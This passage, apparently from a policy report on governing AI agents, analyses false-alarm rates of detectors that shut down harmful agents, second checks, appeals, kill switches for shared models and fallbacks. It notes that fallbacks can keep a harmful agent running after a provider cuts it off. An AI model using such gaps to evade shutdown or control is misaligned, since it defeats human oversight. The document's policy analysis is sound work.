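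One way to separate security concerns from competitive ones would be to let sites limit how agents behave and require the largest sites to apply the same limits to their own agents. The limits could cover how fast an agent may send requests, for example, or whether it must sign them. A site could then refuse Muse for mishandling passwords, but not because it belongs to Meta. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't require this, and such a rule would be less necessary for a small shop with little market power.

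### Agents shut down by mistake

Even a very accurate detector can make mostly mistaken shutdowns if harmful agents are rare. Suppose that 10 million agents are running and 1,000 of them are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- harmful agents stopped: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- harmless agents stopped: 9,999,000 × 0.001 = 9,999
- share of shutdowns that are mistakes: 9,999 ÷ (990 + 9,999) = 91%

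The result depends heavily on how common harmful agents are. If 100,000 of the 10 million were harmful, the same detector would shut down 99,000 of them and 9,900 harmless ones, so only 9% of the shutdowns would be mistakes. A detector that works well in a test where half the agents are malicious may therefore perform badly on an open network.

Repeated scans flag more harmless agents. If the detector scans every agent once a day and its errors are random, the chance that a harmless agent gets through a year without a false alarm is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. Roughly 3 million harmless agents would be flagged at least once that year.

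A second check can remove most of the mistakes. Suppose it confirms the detector's flag for 95% of the harmful agents and only 5% of the harmless ones. About 940 harmful agents and 500 harmless ones would then be shut down, so mistakes would make up 35% of shutdowns instead of 91%. But the second check would also let about 50 more harmful agents keep running.

The check has to use evidence that the detector didn't. If it used the same signals and confirmed half of the false alarms, it would still shut down about 5,000 harmless agents, and 84% of shutdowns would be mistakes. People could look at other evidence, for example by phoning the owner, but at ten minutes per case, reviewing the 10,989 flagged agents would take about 1,830 hours, a day's work for 229 people.

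Services should restrict flagged agents while they wait for the second check. With a graduated response, a service slows an agent down first and shuts it down only after that check. An agent limited to one call a minute could make 60 calls in an hour, compared with 7,200 at two calls a second. Slowing an agent does little good if a single call can empty a bank account, so a payment service should hold large transfers instead.

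Quick appeals reduce the harm from each mistake, though not the number of mistakes. The table assumes that the owner of every harmless agent appeals successfully, after either three days or four hours.

| Response | Harmful agents stopped | Harmless agents shut down | Hours lost, 3-day appeal | Hours lost, 4-hour appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shutdown | 990 | 9,999 | 720,000 | 40,000 |
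| Slow down, then second check | 940 | 500 | 36,000 | 2,000 |

The two remedies together cut the lost time by a factor of 360. The other 9,499 harmless agents still run slowly until the second check clears them, but most owners would hardly notice an hour's delay. However, the figures understate how long appeals would take, because the workshop's owner might not realise that her agent has stopped until the plywood fails to arrive, and she would need to know whom to contact. Appeals also have to be open to the person who suffers the loss, but the AI Kill Switch Act provides them for the company that runs the model.

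Automated checks have already blocked legitimate use by mistake. The gateway in *Optional Traps* cut off a legitimate agent, and AI providers' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

### When a shared model stops

Shutting down one agent by mistake may delay an order of plywood, but shutting down a model that thousands of organisations share could interrupt hospitals, banks and airlines at the same time. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that government shutdown orders could put business continuity at risk. This concern became more than theoretical in June 2026, when two Anthropic models were ordered offline.

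The best loss figures come from a different kind of outage, caused by a faulty update that CrowdStrike distributed to its security sensor on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike now uses this kind of program to stop rogue agents. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in such outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion of this and banks $1.15 billion. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, put its own loss at $500 million. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total, leaving the companies to bear $4.3 billion to $4.9 billion.

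Halting a model would probably do less damage per customer. The customer's computers would keep working, staff could do some tasks by hand, and the provider could restore the service without anyone visiting each machine. But these advantages shrink as organisations give agents more work and keep fewer people who know how to do it.

Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* recommends putting a proxy between an agent and its model, so that a company can switch to another provider or to an open-source model on its own servers. The recommendation is sensible, though Gartner sells advice on such systems. A company has to test the replacement beforehand, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions.

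Fallbacks can also fail together. Suppose one provider serves half the market and two others serve a quarter each. If the largest stops and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each must handle twice its normal load. Without spare capacity, they would slow down or turn customers away, including existing ones.

A good fallback also makes a kill switch less effective. Moving the workshop's agent to another model solves the problem if the fault lies in the original model, but if it lies in the agent's instructions, the fallback keeps a harmful agent running after the provider has cut it off. Providers could deal with this by telling customers why they stopped the service. A customer could then switch models automatically after a general shutdown but would need a person's approval after a suspension of its own account.

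A provider could offer hospitals and other critical services an earlier version of the model, or keep only the safest functions running. The earlier version helps only if it lacks the fault. Otherwise the hospital needs staff who can manage without the model, and it has to pay to train them even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Large firms, small users and researchers

Large firms lose the most money in an outage, but they can spread the cost of preparing for one over many agents. They can spread the cost of identity checks too. If setting up a verified identity takes €1,500 of staff time, a hosting company with 300 customers can recover it by charging each of them €5. A developer who runs one agent on her own server pays the full €1,500. Many small users will therefore go through large hosts, which gives those hosts more power over them.

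| Cost | Large firm | Individual or small developer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Its name is usually public already | May reveal purchases, opinions or a home address | May reveal an investigation to the company under study |
| Missing documents | Company registration normally suffices | May have no accepted document | May lack a local identity when working abroad |
| Refusal by a gatekeeper | Can negotiate or go to court | Can usually only use another service | Loses access to the evidence |
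| Mistaken shutdown | Has staff to notice it and appeal | May notice late and not know whom to contact | May have to repeat an experiment |
| Halted model | Large losses, but can pay for a fallback | Smaller losses, but may depend on one model | Cannot repeat earlier results on that model |

Negotiation can fail even for a large firm. Constantin notes that Amazon and Meta are business partners, yet Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse and Amazon blocked it. Both companies can afford a long dispute, but a small developer in Meta's position would probably have given in.

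Civil liberties groups have argued part of the case for smaller users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

Compulsory identity is a particular problem for researchers, who sometimes need to find out how a site treats visitors who are not researchers. Chen and colleagues tested how sites respond to different declared names by sending impostor requests, which would have failed if every site had demanded a signature tied to a real operator. A narrow exemption for registered audits could preserve such work, provided sites cannot recognise the auditors and treat them better than everyone else.
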